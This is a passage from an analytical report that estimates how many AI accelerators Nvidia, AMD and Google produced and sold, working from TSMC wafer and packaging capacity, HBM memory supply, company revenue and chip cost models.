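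Epoch AI has put the combined share of advanced logic used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon at 10%, 11% or 12%, depending on the publication. Part of the difference comes from the assumed delay between wafer and sale. For the 12% figure, Epoch AI assumed 16 weeks rather than ten, so it compared the chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Its later estimates put supply for the calendar year at 3.8 million wafers, and changing only that number would lower the 12% to between 10% and 11%.

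The true share may have been higher. TSMC reported that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' logic wafers and packaging cost only $15.3 billion. Sales to other AI chip designers and prices higher than Epoch AI assumed could each explain some of the gap. But even if the whole gap were uncounted logic wafers, accelerators would have accounted for less than a quarter of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm revenue, so the limit would still have been loose.

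Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a "softer constraint" because other customers were using most of TSMC's logic capacity, and AI companies could outbid them for it. AI companies were already using almost all of the packaging capacity, so they had little left to gain by outbidding others.

### Why the limit is tighter in 2026

Accelerators from several companies are now moving to 3 nm at the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 among the chips on the 3 nm family. AMD had already moved with its MI350X. Nvidia's Vera processors and many of the network chips in AI data centres also need 3 nm wafers.

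They expect AI products to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include processors and network chips as well as accelerators, so multiplying all the AI wafers by the number of accelerators per wafer would overcount accelerators. Even so, a limit within a factor of two of actual use is far more informative than the 2025 limit.

TSMC can do little to raise output quickly, because it has to build more clean-room space before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues expect it to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC has also been converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, so forecasting each node separately is risky. In October, 郑 reported that the company planned three more 3 nm factories, and that its chief executive could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

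In the meantime, more wafers for one customer mean fewer for another. Chen reports that Amazon's chip subsidiary received more 3 nm capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Phones are the most likely source of extra wafers, since expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing demand for phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 25% of the 437,000 phone wafers planned for 2026 to AI would provide enough for about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more seventh-generation TPUs.

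That is about 6.4 Rubins per wafer. If Rubin's two main dies are about the size of Blackwell's, even a 50% yield should give about 14. The calculation probably includes the Vera processors and network chips that go with each Rubin, and it may also assume a low yield. An analyst who used 14 would estimate more than twice as many Rubins from the same wafers.

### Memory as a second limit

HBM gives a tighter limit for 2025, since the four designers bought about 90% of it by value. But memory makers do not consistently report their HBM revenue, so analysts have to estimate the size of the market before they can use it to count chips.

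Epoch AI estimates total HBM revenue by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, as estimated by the research firm Counterpoint. Micron, for example, reported HBM revenue of more than $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025. That implies a total market of about $6.7 billion if Micron's share were 15%, or $5 billion if it were 20%. Because Micron is a small supplier, an error of a few percentage points in its share changes the total a lot. SK Hynix is larger, but Epoch AI first has to work out its HBM revenue from its sales of DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. HBM made up 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024.

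The annual totals are more reliable. Micron has put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion, close to Micron's totals partly because Epoch AI checked its figures against them.

To turn dollars into chips, let $M$ be the size of the market, $a$ the customer's share of it, $q$ the price per gigabyte, $G$ the gigabytes in each chip and $y_p$ the packaging yield. Then

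$$N \le \frac{M \times a \times y_p}{q \times G}$$

This estimate is an upper limit because a customer may buy memory and not use it that year. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of 2025 HBM spending at 68%, which comes to $23.8 billion. Prices are less certain. Epoch AI cites $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2e, an older generation, and the HBM3e in Nvidia's recent chips probably costs more. The table therefore uses $15 and an illustrative $20 per gigabyte, with a packaging yield of 95%, to show how many chips Nvidia could have made if it had made only one model.

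| Model | Memory per chip | Limit at $15 per GB | Limit at $20 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 10.7 million | 8.0 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 7.9 million | 5.9 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 5.2 million | 3.9 million |

Nvidia made a mixture of chips. If it made the 6.7 million accelerators estimated from packaging, the average chip could hold at most 225 GB if HBM cost $15 per gigabyte, or 169 GB at $20. Both averages are believable for a year in which Nvidia went from selling many H200s to selling mostly B300s. At $25 the average would be at most 135 GB, less than an H200 holds, so either the price or the packaging estimate would have to be wrong. The memory figures therefore support the packaging estimate but don't narrow it much, at least until HBM prices are better known.

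Unused stock lowers the limit slightly. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of this was for GPUs and that half of the GPU portion was HBM. That puts the unused HBM at $1.4 billion, or about 6% of Nvidia's memory purchases for the year.

The amount of memory in each chip also changes quickly, so accelerator production doesn't necessarily double when the HBM market does. A B300 has 50% more HBM than a B200, so the same supply is enough for a third fewer chips.

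### The unexplained memory of late 2024

Comparing supply with known demand can also reveal buyers whom no one was counting. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign 36% of the HBM supply to the four American designers. That was about $2.65 billion of memory in a market of $7.5 billion. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives 38%.)

Chinese companies were probably buying much of it before new US controls on HBM sales to China took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December alone. Epoch AI assumes these were mostly 16 GB stacks, because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has 64 GB in four stacks. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two-thirds of the unexplained amount.

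The 36% is weak evidence by itself, because the four designers used only 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, leaving about a third of supply unexplained in every quarter. The value of this unexplained supply rose by about $1 billion in the last quarter as the market grew. The better evidence is that the unexplained share fell to 15%, or about $940 million, in the first quarter of 2025, when the controls were in force. This timing fits Chinese stockpiling well, and random error would be unlikely to produce it.

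A stockpile would be harder to detect from this kind of evidence alone, because the unexplained part also contains purchases by smaller designers, stock held by suppliers and any errors in Epoch AI's own estimates. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when it assumes companies used their memory. For all of 2025, its simulations give only about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated HBM use exceeded the total supply.

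### Which input was scarcest

The lowest limit at any given time caps production. The share of supply used by the four designers roughly indicates which limit that was.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS used | Share of HBM used | Likely scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% | Packaging |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% | Packaging |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% | Memory |

The 64% understates how scarce memory was in late 2024, because Chinese buyers were taking much of the rest. By the end of 2025 those buyers had largely left the market, and the four designers were using nearly everything the memory makers could produce. A count for late 2025 based on packaging capacity therefore needs to be checked against memory supply.

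Analysts disagree about the main bottleneck in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues said it was logic wafers, followed by memory, and that packaging was easing. In May, Epoch AI still expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, and noted reports that customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans logic wafers and packaging together, because it has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't supply. By September, Chen's sources described both 3 nm wafers and CoWoS as short.

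Memory makers have their own reasons to expand slowly. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, rising to nearly four times with HBM4, which Rubin uses. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it can be at least as profitable as HBM.

Analysts can use their figures to calculate a memory limit for 2026 without using prices. They estimate that a 25% cut in consumer electronics would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That implies total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes, which is enough for 15 million chips with 288 GB each. The 9.6 million Nvidia GPUs in Chan and colleagues' packaging forecast would need about 2.5 billion gigabytes, or 57% of the total. Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 was larger, at least by value,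 so there appears to be enough memory for the forecast.

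## Counting Nvidia and AMD chips from revenue and prices

Estimating chip counts from revenue starts with a more reliable figure than estimating them from packaging or memory, because Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. Most of the uncertainty is in the prices customers pay, which Nvidia does not publish.

Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips in four steps:

1. Take Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue, which covers accelerators, CPUs and servers but leaves out most networking equipment.
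2. Remove software and cloud services. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue.
3. Split the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say on earnings calls.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average selling price.

If $R$ is compute revenue, $h$ the hardware share, $s_i$ the share of hardware revenue from model $i$ and $p_i$ its price, then

$$N = \sum_i \frac{h \times s_i \times R}{p_i}$$

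### One quarter of Nvidia sales

Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.03 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. At a hardware share of 97%, $41.7 billion of that came from hardware.

The B300 brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter. Nvidia was still selling some Hoppers, which make up an assumed 5% of the total in the table. The Blackwell prices are Epoch AI's for the GB200 and GB300, the versions paired with Nvidia's Grace CPUs, because Nvidia sells most Blackwells in that form. The central count uses the geometric mean of each price range.

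| Model | Revenue | Price range | Chips at high price | Central count | Chips at low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 70,000 | 81,000 | 95,000 |
| GB200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 315,000 | 355,000 | 401,000 |
| GB300 | $26.4 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 539,000 | 613,000 | 696,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 0.92 million | 1.05 million | 1.19 million |

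Moving every price from the top of its range to the bottom raises the count by 29%. The errors in the three prices are probably correlated. For example, if Epoch AI has underestimated the discounts that large buyers get, all three prices are too high. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range for the count would be narrower.

The split of revenue between models matters less. If the GB300 had brought in half of Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds, the total number of chips would rise by about 2%. If Hoppers had brought in 15% of revenue instead of 5%, it would rise by about 6%, but total computing power would fall because a Hopper is much less powerful than a Blackwell.

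A low-priced chip can change the count more. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion, or about $99.2 billion without software and cloud services. Blackwell brought in $11 billion of that, and the H20, a weakened chip for China, brought in about 13%, or $12.9 billion. That leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200. Epoch AI puts their 2024 prices at $25,000 to $32,000, which gives 2.4 million to 3.0 million chips.

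The H20 cost only about $12,200, so $12.9 billion would have bought about 1.06 million of them. H20s accounted for 13% of revenue but roughly a quarter of the chips. Reuters reported that analysts put 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million, which supports the 13% share but is weaker evidence for the price, because Epoch AI used similar reports to choose its price range.

### What the price has to cover

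The price in the formula is Nvidia's compute revenue per accelerator, including revenue from anything else Nvidia sells alongside it. Published prices may be for a bare accelerator, a server with eight of them or a rack with 72, so analysts have to adjust them.

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $270,000, or $34,000 per GPU. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in a complete server, dividing H100 revenue by the GPU-only price would have overcounted the chips by 38%.

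Other companies assembled most of the servers that used Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At SemiAnalysis's prices, parts other than GPUs make up 28% of a server's cost, so those parts would account for only about 6% of data-centre revenue.

#### Discounts

Large customers pay less than advertised prices. Epoch AI collected public listings for H100 servers and found that prices stayed around $35,000 per GPU. But by 2025, SemiAnalysis put the cost of an entire server for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at $190,000, or less than $24,000 per GPU. An analyst who divided revenue by the listed prices would have missed the fall in price and counted too few chips.

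Even Epoch AI's price ranges involve judgement. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000, but Epoch AI's range for that year starts at $25,000. Epoch AI raised the range to allow for server revenue and to fit a sales total that Nvidia later disclosed, so its Hopper count is not fully independent of that total. The H200 may also have raised the average price. It has 61 GB more memory than the H100, which adds about $1,000 to the manufacturing cost and, at Nvidia's usual margin of about 75%, about $4,000 to the price.

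#### Racks and networking

For Blackwell, the best-documented prices are for whole NVL72 racks. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, depending on the customer. But a rack contains a lot of networking equipment, whose revenue Nvidia reports separately.

Epoch AI uses networking's share of data-centre revenue, which was 18% in one quarter of 2025, as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Epoch AI chose a range of $35,000 to $40,000, then widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The bank HSBC put the price of a rack at $2.6 million. The same 18% deduction would leave about $30,000 per GPU, which is below Epoch AI's range and would raise the GB200 count in the table from 355,000 to about 440,000.

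The GB300's price is less certain because Epoch AI estimates it by adding 10% to 20% to the GB200's. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU before any deduction for networking. But Apple is a small buyer of AI hardware and probably got a smaller discount. Epoch AI's Blackwell total through October 2025 was about 15% below the number Nvidia disclosed, so its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high.

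The most serious mistake is to combine a figure that includes networking with one that excludes it. Dividing compute revenue by the full price of a rack, about $47,000 per GPU, would give about a fifth fewer GB200s than dividing it by Epoch AI's central price. Dividing all data-centre revenue by a price that excludes networking would overstate the number of chips, by 19% in the quarter to October 2025.

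#### Several generations at once

Nvidia rarely gives a complete breakdown of sales by model. Its managers have said, for instance, that Blackwell was "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in one quarter of 2025 and that the B300 had brought in "tens of billions" of dollars by July. Epoch AI fills the gaps with its own estimates.

It also counts H200s with H100s and the less powerful B100s with B200s, and it assumes that Nvidia sold no L40s, a cheaper data-centre GPU. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. At Epoch AI's H100 price for that year, counting $2.5 billion of L40 revenue as H100 revenue would overstate H100 sales by about 80,000 chips.

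#### Fiscal quarters

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. Its third fiscal quarter runs from late July to late October, so an estimate for July to September has to combine about a third of one Nvidia quarter with two-thirds of the next. Applying those weights to Nvidia's quarterly revenue table gives about $47.8 billion of data-centre revenue for July to September 2025. Using the third fiscal quarter unchanged would give $51.2 billion, which is 7% too high.

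For a whole year the error is smaller. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, from late January 2025 to late January 2026, was $193.7 billion, about 5% more than in calendar 2025. An occasional extra week also distorts growth rates. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, up 12% from the previous quarter. But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the quarter has an extra week, making it 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%.

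### AMD's missing revenue figure

AMD is Nvidia's largest competitor in accelerators that any company can buy. Its accelerators are harder to count because it reports one data-centre revenue figure that combines Instinct accelerators with EPYC server CPUs. Analysts therefore have to estimate accelerator revenue as well as price.

AMD said that its Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI assumes $0.7 billion for the first quarter, when sales were just starting to grow. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the second half, which Epoch AI divides into quarters of $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion.

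The two disclosures constrain the annual total more tightly than the quarterly figures. Both are minimums because AMD said "exceeded". Epoch AI gives the total as about $5 billion but lists Instinct's share of the year's data-centre revenue as 44%, which would be $5.5 billion.

About 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips went into El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, and Epoch AI infers a price of $6,000 to $7,500 each from the machine's cost. If the rest of AMD's $5 billion in accelerator revenue came from the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD sold between 360,000 and 520,000 accelerators in 2024. The top of that range is 46% above the bottom, even without allowing for uncertainty in the $5 billion.

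Epoch AI has no comparable disclosure for 2025, so it infers Instinct's share of data-centre revenue from AMD's comments and from events that affected sales. In April, new US export controls blocked the MI308, which AMD had designed for China. Demand for the MI325X was also weak, and the next-generation MI350 series only began to raise sales in the third quarter.

| Quarter of 2025 | Data-centre revenue | Assumed Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
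|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| Q3 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.3 billion |

These shares are rough judgements, and Epoch AI also gives 35% to 50% for the third quarter in the same documentation.

In the second quarter, the price was uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the MI325X sold for $10,000 to $20,000, a wide range because large buyers may have received discounts when demand was weak. It also estimates that the chip made up 15% to 40% of Instinct revenue. If the rest came from MI300Xs, AMD sold between 49,000 and 130,000 Instinct chips that quarter. The high figure is 2.7 times the low one, compared with 1.3 times for Nvidia's October quarter.

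The split between models also matters more for AMD. The MI350X costs $22,000 to $25,000, nearly twice as much as the MI300X. At midpoint prices, $2 billion would buy 160,000 MI300Xs but only 85,000 MI350Xs. AMD's accelerator revenue could therefore rise sharply in the third quarter of 2025 without much change in chip numbers.

Still, the uncertainty in AMD's count has little effect on the world total. The gap between the high and low counts for AMD's second quarter is about 80,000 chips, compared with 270,000 for Nvidia's October quarter.

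Epoch AI's quarterly figures for Instinct's share of revenue end in the third quarter of 2025, and applying them to 2026 would be risky. Demand for server CPUs has grown since then, so an analyst who kept the share fixed would count some of the growth in CPU sales as accelerator sales. On $4.34 billion of revenue, an error of ten percentage points in the share would change the estimate by about 18,000 MI350Xs.

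### Nvidia's 2026 results and the start of Rubin

In May 2026, Nvidia changed the main breakdown of its data-centre revenue from compute and networking to type of customer (Nvidia, 2026). "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Nvidia reported both breakdowns for the quarter that ended in April.

The August press release left out the old split. But Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter, which is enough to work out both figures. The January split in the table also comes from growth rates.

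| Quarter ended | Data-centre revenue | Compute | Networking | Networking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $43.0 billion | $8.2 billion | 16% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | about $51 billion | about $11 billion | 18% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | $14.8 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $71.5 billion | about $17.5 billion | 20% |

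The new customer categories are a poor substitute. They could improve estimates of discounts only slightly. Hyperscalers pay less than smaller cloud companies, but SemiAnalysis's rack prices differ by about 9% between the two groups, so moving a tenth of revenue from one to the other would change the average price by about 1%. The categories may also be unstable, since Nvidia seems to have moved some customers between them. It originally reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the April quarter. In August it reported $49 billion for the July quarter and called this growth of 13%, which implies about $43 billion for April.

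If all of the July quarter's hardware revenue had come from GB300s at Epoch AI's 2025 prices, Nvidia would have sold 1.4 million to 1.8 million accelerators, with a central figure of 1.6 million. It also sold some Hoppers to China under US licences, but these brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue. Even at $22,000 each, that is at most about 40,000 chips.

Chips are harder to count in the next quarter because Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026. Nvidia expected Rubin to bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. It then reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Rubin's part of that at $20 billion, or about 19%. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither the number of units nor an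 average price.

Analysts can use Nvidia's statements about electrical power to bound the price of a GPU. The company estimates that its revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data-centre capacity has grown from $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. It also expects a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is about $113,000 per GPU. This is probably close to a ceiling, because the $40 billion also covers networking, CPUs and racks of Groq chips, a separate kind of accelerator that Nvidia now sells for running models.

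A Rubin is unlikely to cost less than a GB300, so about $43,000 is a reasonable minimum. If the price per GPU rose in line with revenue per gigawatt, it would be about $69,000.

| Assumed revenue per Rubin | Rubins sold for $20 billion |
|---|---|
| $43,000 | 460,000 |
| $69,000 | 290,000 |
| $113,000 | 180,000 |

The right price to divide by depends on what the $20 billion includes. If it covers everything in the racks, the price should too, and the lower counts are more likely.

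### Whether racks weaken the method

The count can be just as reliable when GPUs are sold in complete racks. Each rack holds a fixed number of GPUs, so dividing a good estimate of the rack price by that number would give the revenue per GPU, as long as the price covers the same equipment as the revenue figure. The standard design also removes some of the earlier uncertainty about who assembled the server.

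The method has become weaker because Nvidia sells more kinds of equipment and gives less detail about the revenue from each. Its Grace CPUs brought in more than $5 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, only about 2% of compute revenue. But Nvidia now sells its Vera CPUs separately as well as with Rubin, and sees demand for about $20 billion of server CPUs in total. Revenue from CPUs sold on their own and from Groq racks should not count towards GPUs.

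Suppose that in the October 2026 quarter networking still made up 20% of revenue outside Rubin, and all the remaining hardware was GB300s at 2025 prices. Adding the range for Rubin gives a total of 1.6 million to 2.3 million accelerators. The high end is 44% above the low end, compared with 29% a year earlier. If networking's share could be from 15% to 25%, the range widens to between 1.5 million and 2.4 million, and the gap grows to 60%. Nvidia could remove most of the extra uncertainty by publishing the compute split and an average price for Rubin.

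Memory has become so expensive that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. Its price increases take effect in the following quarter, so analysts who keep using the old prices will count too many chips. Nvidia has also begun to guarantee some cloud companies a minimum income in return for a share of their rental revenue, which it expects to bring in billions of dollars over time. If it reports this money as data-centre revenue, analysts will have to subtract it before dividing by a chip price.

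## Counting custom chips and inventories with cost models

Analysts can estimate how many chips Nvidia and AMD sell by dividing revenue by price, because many companies buy these chips and some of the prices become public. Custom chips have no market price. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom under a private contract, and neither company publishes the price. Analysts therefore estimate it from the cost of making a TPU and Broadcom's profit margin.

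Google buys several versions of the TPU at once, and their costs differ. If $S$ is total spending, $s_i$ the share that goes to version $i$, $c_i$ the cost of making one and $m$ Broadcom's gross margin, then

$$N = \sum_i \frac{s_i \times S \times (1-m)}{c_i}$$

Analysts need a spending figure to use the formula, and Broadcom's accounts help provide one. Amazon publishes no such figure for Trainium, so analysts have to count those chips in other ways, even though SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a Trainium2 at about $4,000.

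### What Google spent in fiscal 2025

Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which includes networking chips as well as custom accelerators, was almost exactly $20 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 2 November 2025. Broadcom said custom accelerators made up 65% of this revenue in the third quarter. Epoch AI assumes the same share for the whole year, which gives $13 billion for custom accelerators.

Google's part of the $13 billion is less certain. In 2024, when Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main customers for custom chips, Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. That left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's capital spending rose about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending rose equally fast, that spending reached $12 billion to $13 billion. The top of that range is too high, because it would leave nothing for Meta. Google also spends capital on buildings and other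 companies' chips, so the growth in its capital spending is only a rough guide to the growth in its TPU spending.

Other analysts' models put Google's spending between $11 billion and $13 billion. Epoch AI settles on a share of about 90%, or roughly $12 billion.

### From parts to a price

Epoch AI divides the cost of a TPU into logic dies, HBM, CoWoS packaging and other parts, such as the circuit board and power delivery. The seventh-generation TPU, called v7 or Ironwood, has two logic dies made on TSMC's 3 nm family and 192 GB of HBM3e, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The table shows how one could estimate the cost from those parts, assuming that the dies are as large as Blackwell's, that 65% of them work and that 20 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer.

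| Part of a TPU v7 | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 39 working dies per $20,000 wafer, two per chip | $1,030 |
| Memory | 192 GB at $15 per GB | $2,880 |
| Packaging | 20 packages per $12,000 wafer | $600 |
| Packaging losses | 5% of packages fail | $240 |
| Other parts | Board, power delivery, assembly, testing | $600 |
| Total | | $5,350 |

The estimated cost falls within Epoch AI's range of $4,600 to $5,500. Memory makes up more than half of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on memory prices. At $20 per gigabyte, the chip would cost about $1,000 more to make.

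Broadcom's margin matters just as much.

| Broadcom's margin | Price as a multiple of cost | Price of a v7 that costs $5,050 | v7s per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | $10,100 | 99,000 |
| 55% | 2.2 | $11,200 | 89,000 |
| 60% | 2.5 | $12,600 | 79,000 |
| 65% | 2.9 | $14,400 | 69,000 |
| 75% | 4.0 | $20,200 | 50,000 |

Lowering the assumed margin from 65% to 50% raises the estimated count by 43%, even if analysts know the spending and the cost exactly. Around 60%, each percentage point of margin changes the count by 2.5%.

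Most of the evidence on the margin comes from remarks to investors. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. During 2025, Broadcom said the chips earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. An analyst on an earnings call in early 2026 suggested 45% to 50%. Tan rejected this and said margins on AI chips would be "fairly consistent" with those in the rest of the semiconductor business.

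Broadcom's semiconductor margin that quarter was 68%. Taken literally, Tan's remark would make the estimated number of TPUs about a fifth lower than a 60% margin does. But Tan had a reason to reassure shareholders, and Epoch AI uses 60% as its main estimate, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. Its median prices are about 2.3 to 2.4 times the midpoints of its cost ranges, which implies a margin of about 57%.

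| TPU version | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

#### Outside estimates of the price

A semiconductor research firm gave prices of $3,000 for the TPU v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch AI's medians. The firm gave only $8,000 for the newer v7, but another analyst put that chip at $13,000, and the technology news site The Information reported $12,000. A billion dollars buys 125,000 chips at $8,000 each but only about 77,000 at $13,000.

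The $8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the cost model. If a v7 costs $5,050 to make and sells for $8,000, Broadcom's margin would be 37%, well below the 45% to 50% that Tan rejected. For the margin to be 60%, the whole chip would have to cost $3,200 to make, barely more than the memory alone at $15 per gigabyte.

A different kind of contract could explain part of the gap. If Broadcom sold Google the memory at cost and earned its 60% margin on everything else, a v7 with the parts in the table above would sell for about $9,000. There is no public evidence that Broadcom does this, but applying one margin to every part is also an assumption.

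### The fiscal 2025 count

In fiscal 2025, Google mostly bought the v6e. It was phasing out the v5e and v5p and just starting to buy the v7. The table splits the $12 billion using Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026, counting two-thirds of the last calendar quarter of 2024 as fiscal 2025. Because the split comes from Epoch AI's own model, the central count illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

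| TPU version | Spending | Chips at high price | Central count | Chips at low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $0.8 billion | 230,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| v5p | $1.3 billion | 170,000 | 220,000 | 260,000 |
| v6e | $8.9 billion | 1.78 million | 2.17 million | 2.62 million |
| v7 | $1.0 billion | 70,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | $12.0 billion | 2.2 million | 2.8 million | 3.4 million |

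The high count is 50% above the low one, compared with a 29% gap for Nvidia's quarter to October 2025. The four prices are probably all too high or all too low, because they are based on the same estimate of Broadcom's margin. Letting spending vary from $11 billion to $13 billion widens the range to 2.1–3.7 million chips.

The split between versions could also be wrong. Google publishes no breakdown, so Epoch AI relies on product announcements, industry reports and conversations with experts. The split is easier to estimate for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips because TPU production switches quickly from one version to the next, as it did from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024, while Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Moving a tenth of the year's spending from the v6e to the v7 would lower the total by about 190,000 chips, or 7%.

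Estimates for a new chip version are especially uncertain. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated 729,000 v6es, with a 90% interval of 563,000 to 921,000. Its estimate for the newer v7 was 51,000, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000. The upper bound for the v7 is more than three times the lower bound.

### TPUs in 2026

Google's spending rose as it moved to the v7, but the number of chips fell because each v7 costs three times as much as a v6e. Epoch AI estimated 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, down from about 780,000 in the third quarter of 2025.

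Epoch AI made that estimate from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the quarter to early May 2026. Broadcom expected networking to rise from about a third of this revenue to 40%, leaving $6.42 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assumed TPUs made up 85% of that, or $5.46 billion. Using the 65% custom-chip share from 2025 would have overstated custom-chip revenue by 8%.

The forecast was accurate. Broadcom reported $10.8 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Broadcom Q2 semiconductor revenue from AI climbs 143%*. But the central count of 441,000 TPUs looks low. At Epoch AI's median prices, that many TPUs in the estimated mix would cost about $4.3 billion, not $5.46 billion. Part of the difference arises because the calendar quarter includes January, which belongs to Broadcom's previous fiscal quarter. The estimate's 90% interval, 261,000 to 628,000, is wide enough to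 cover the rest.

Shipments have since grown quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You and Venkat Somala (Epoch AI *Data Insights*, November 2026), estimates them at roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter. That is about 65% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter figure of about 485,000.

The 800,000 figure can be checked against Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended around the start of August, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*. The company forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. July to September includes one month of the earlier quarter and two of the later one, so AI chip revenue for those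 three months would be about $20.0 billion. The table uses the same shares as in the spring, with 60% of that revenue from custom chips and 85% of the custom chip revenue from TPUs.

| Period | AI chip revenue | TPU revenue | Revenue per chip if 800,000 shipped | Chips at $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal third quarter | $16.7 billion | $8.5 billion | $10,600 | 710,000 |
| July to September | $20.0 billion | $10.2 billion | $12,800 | 850,000 |

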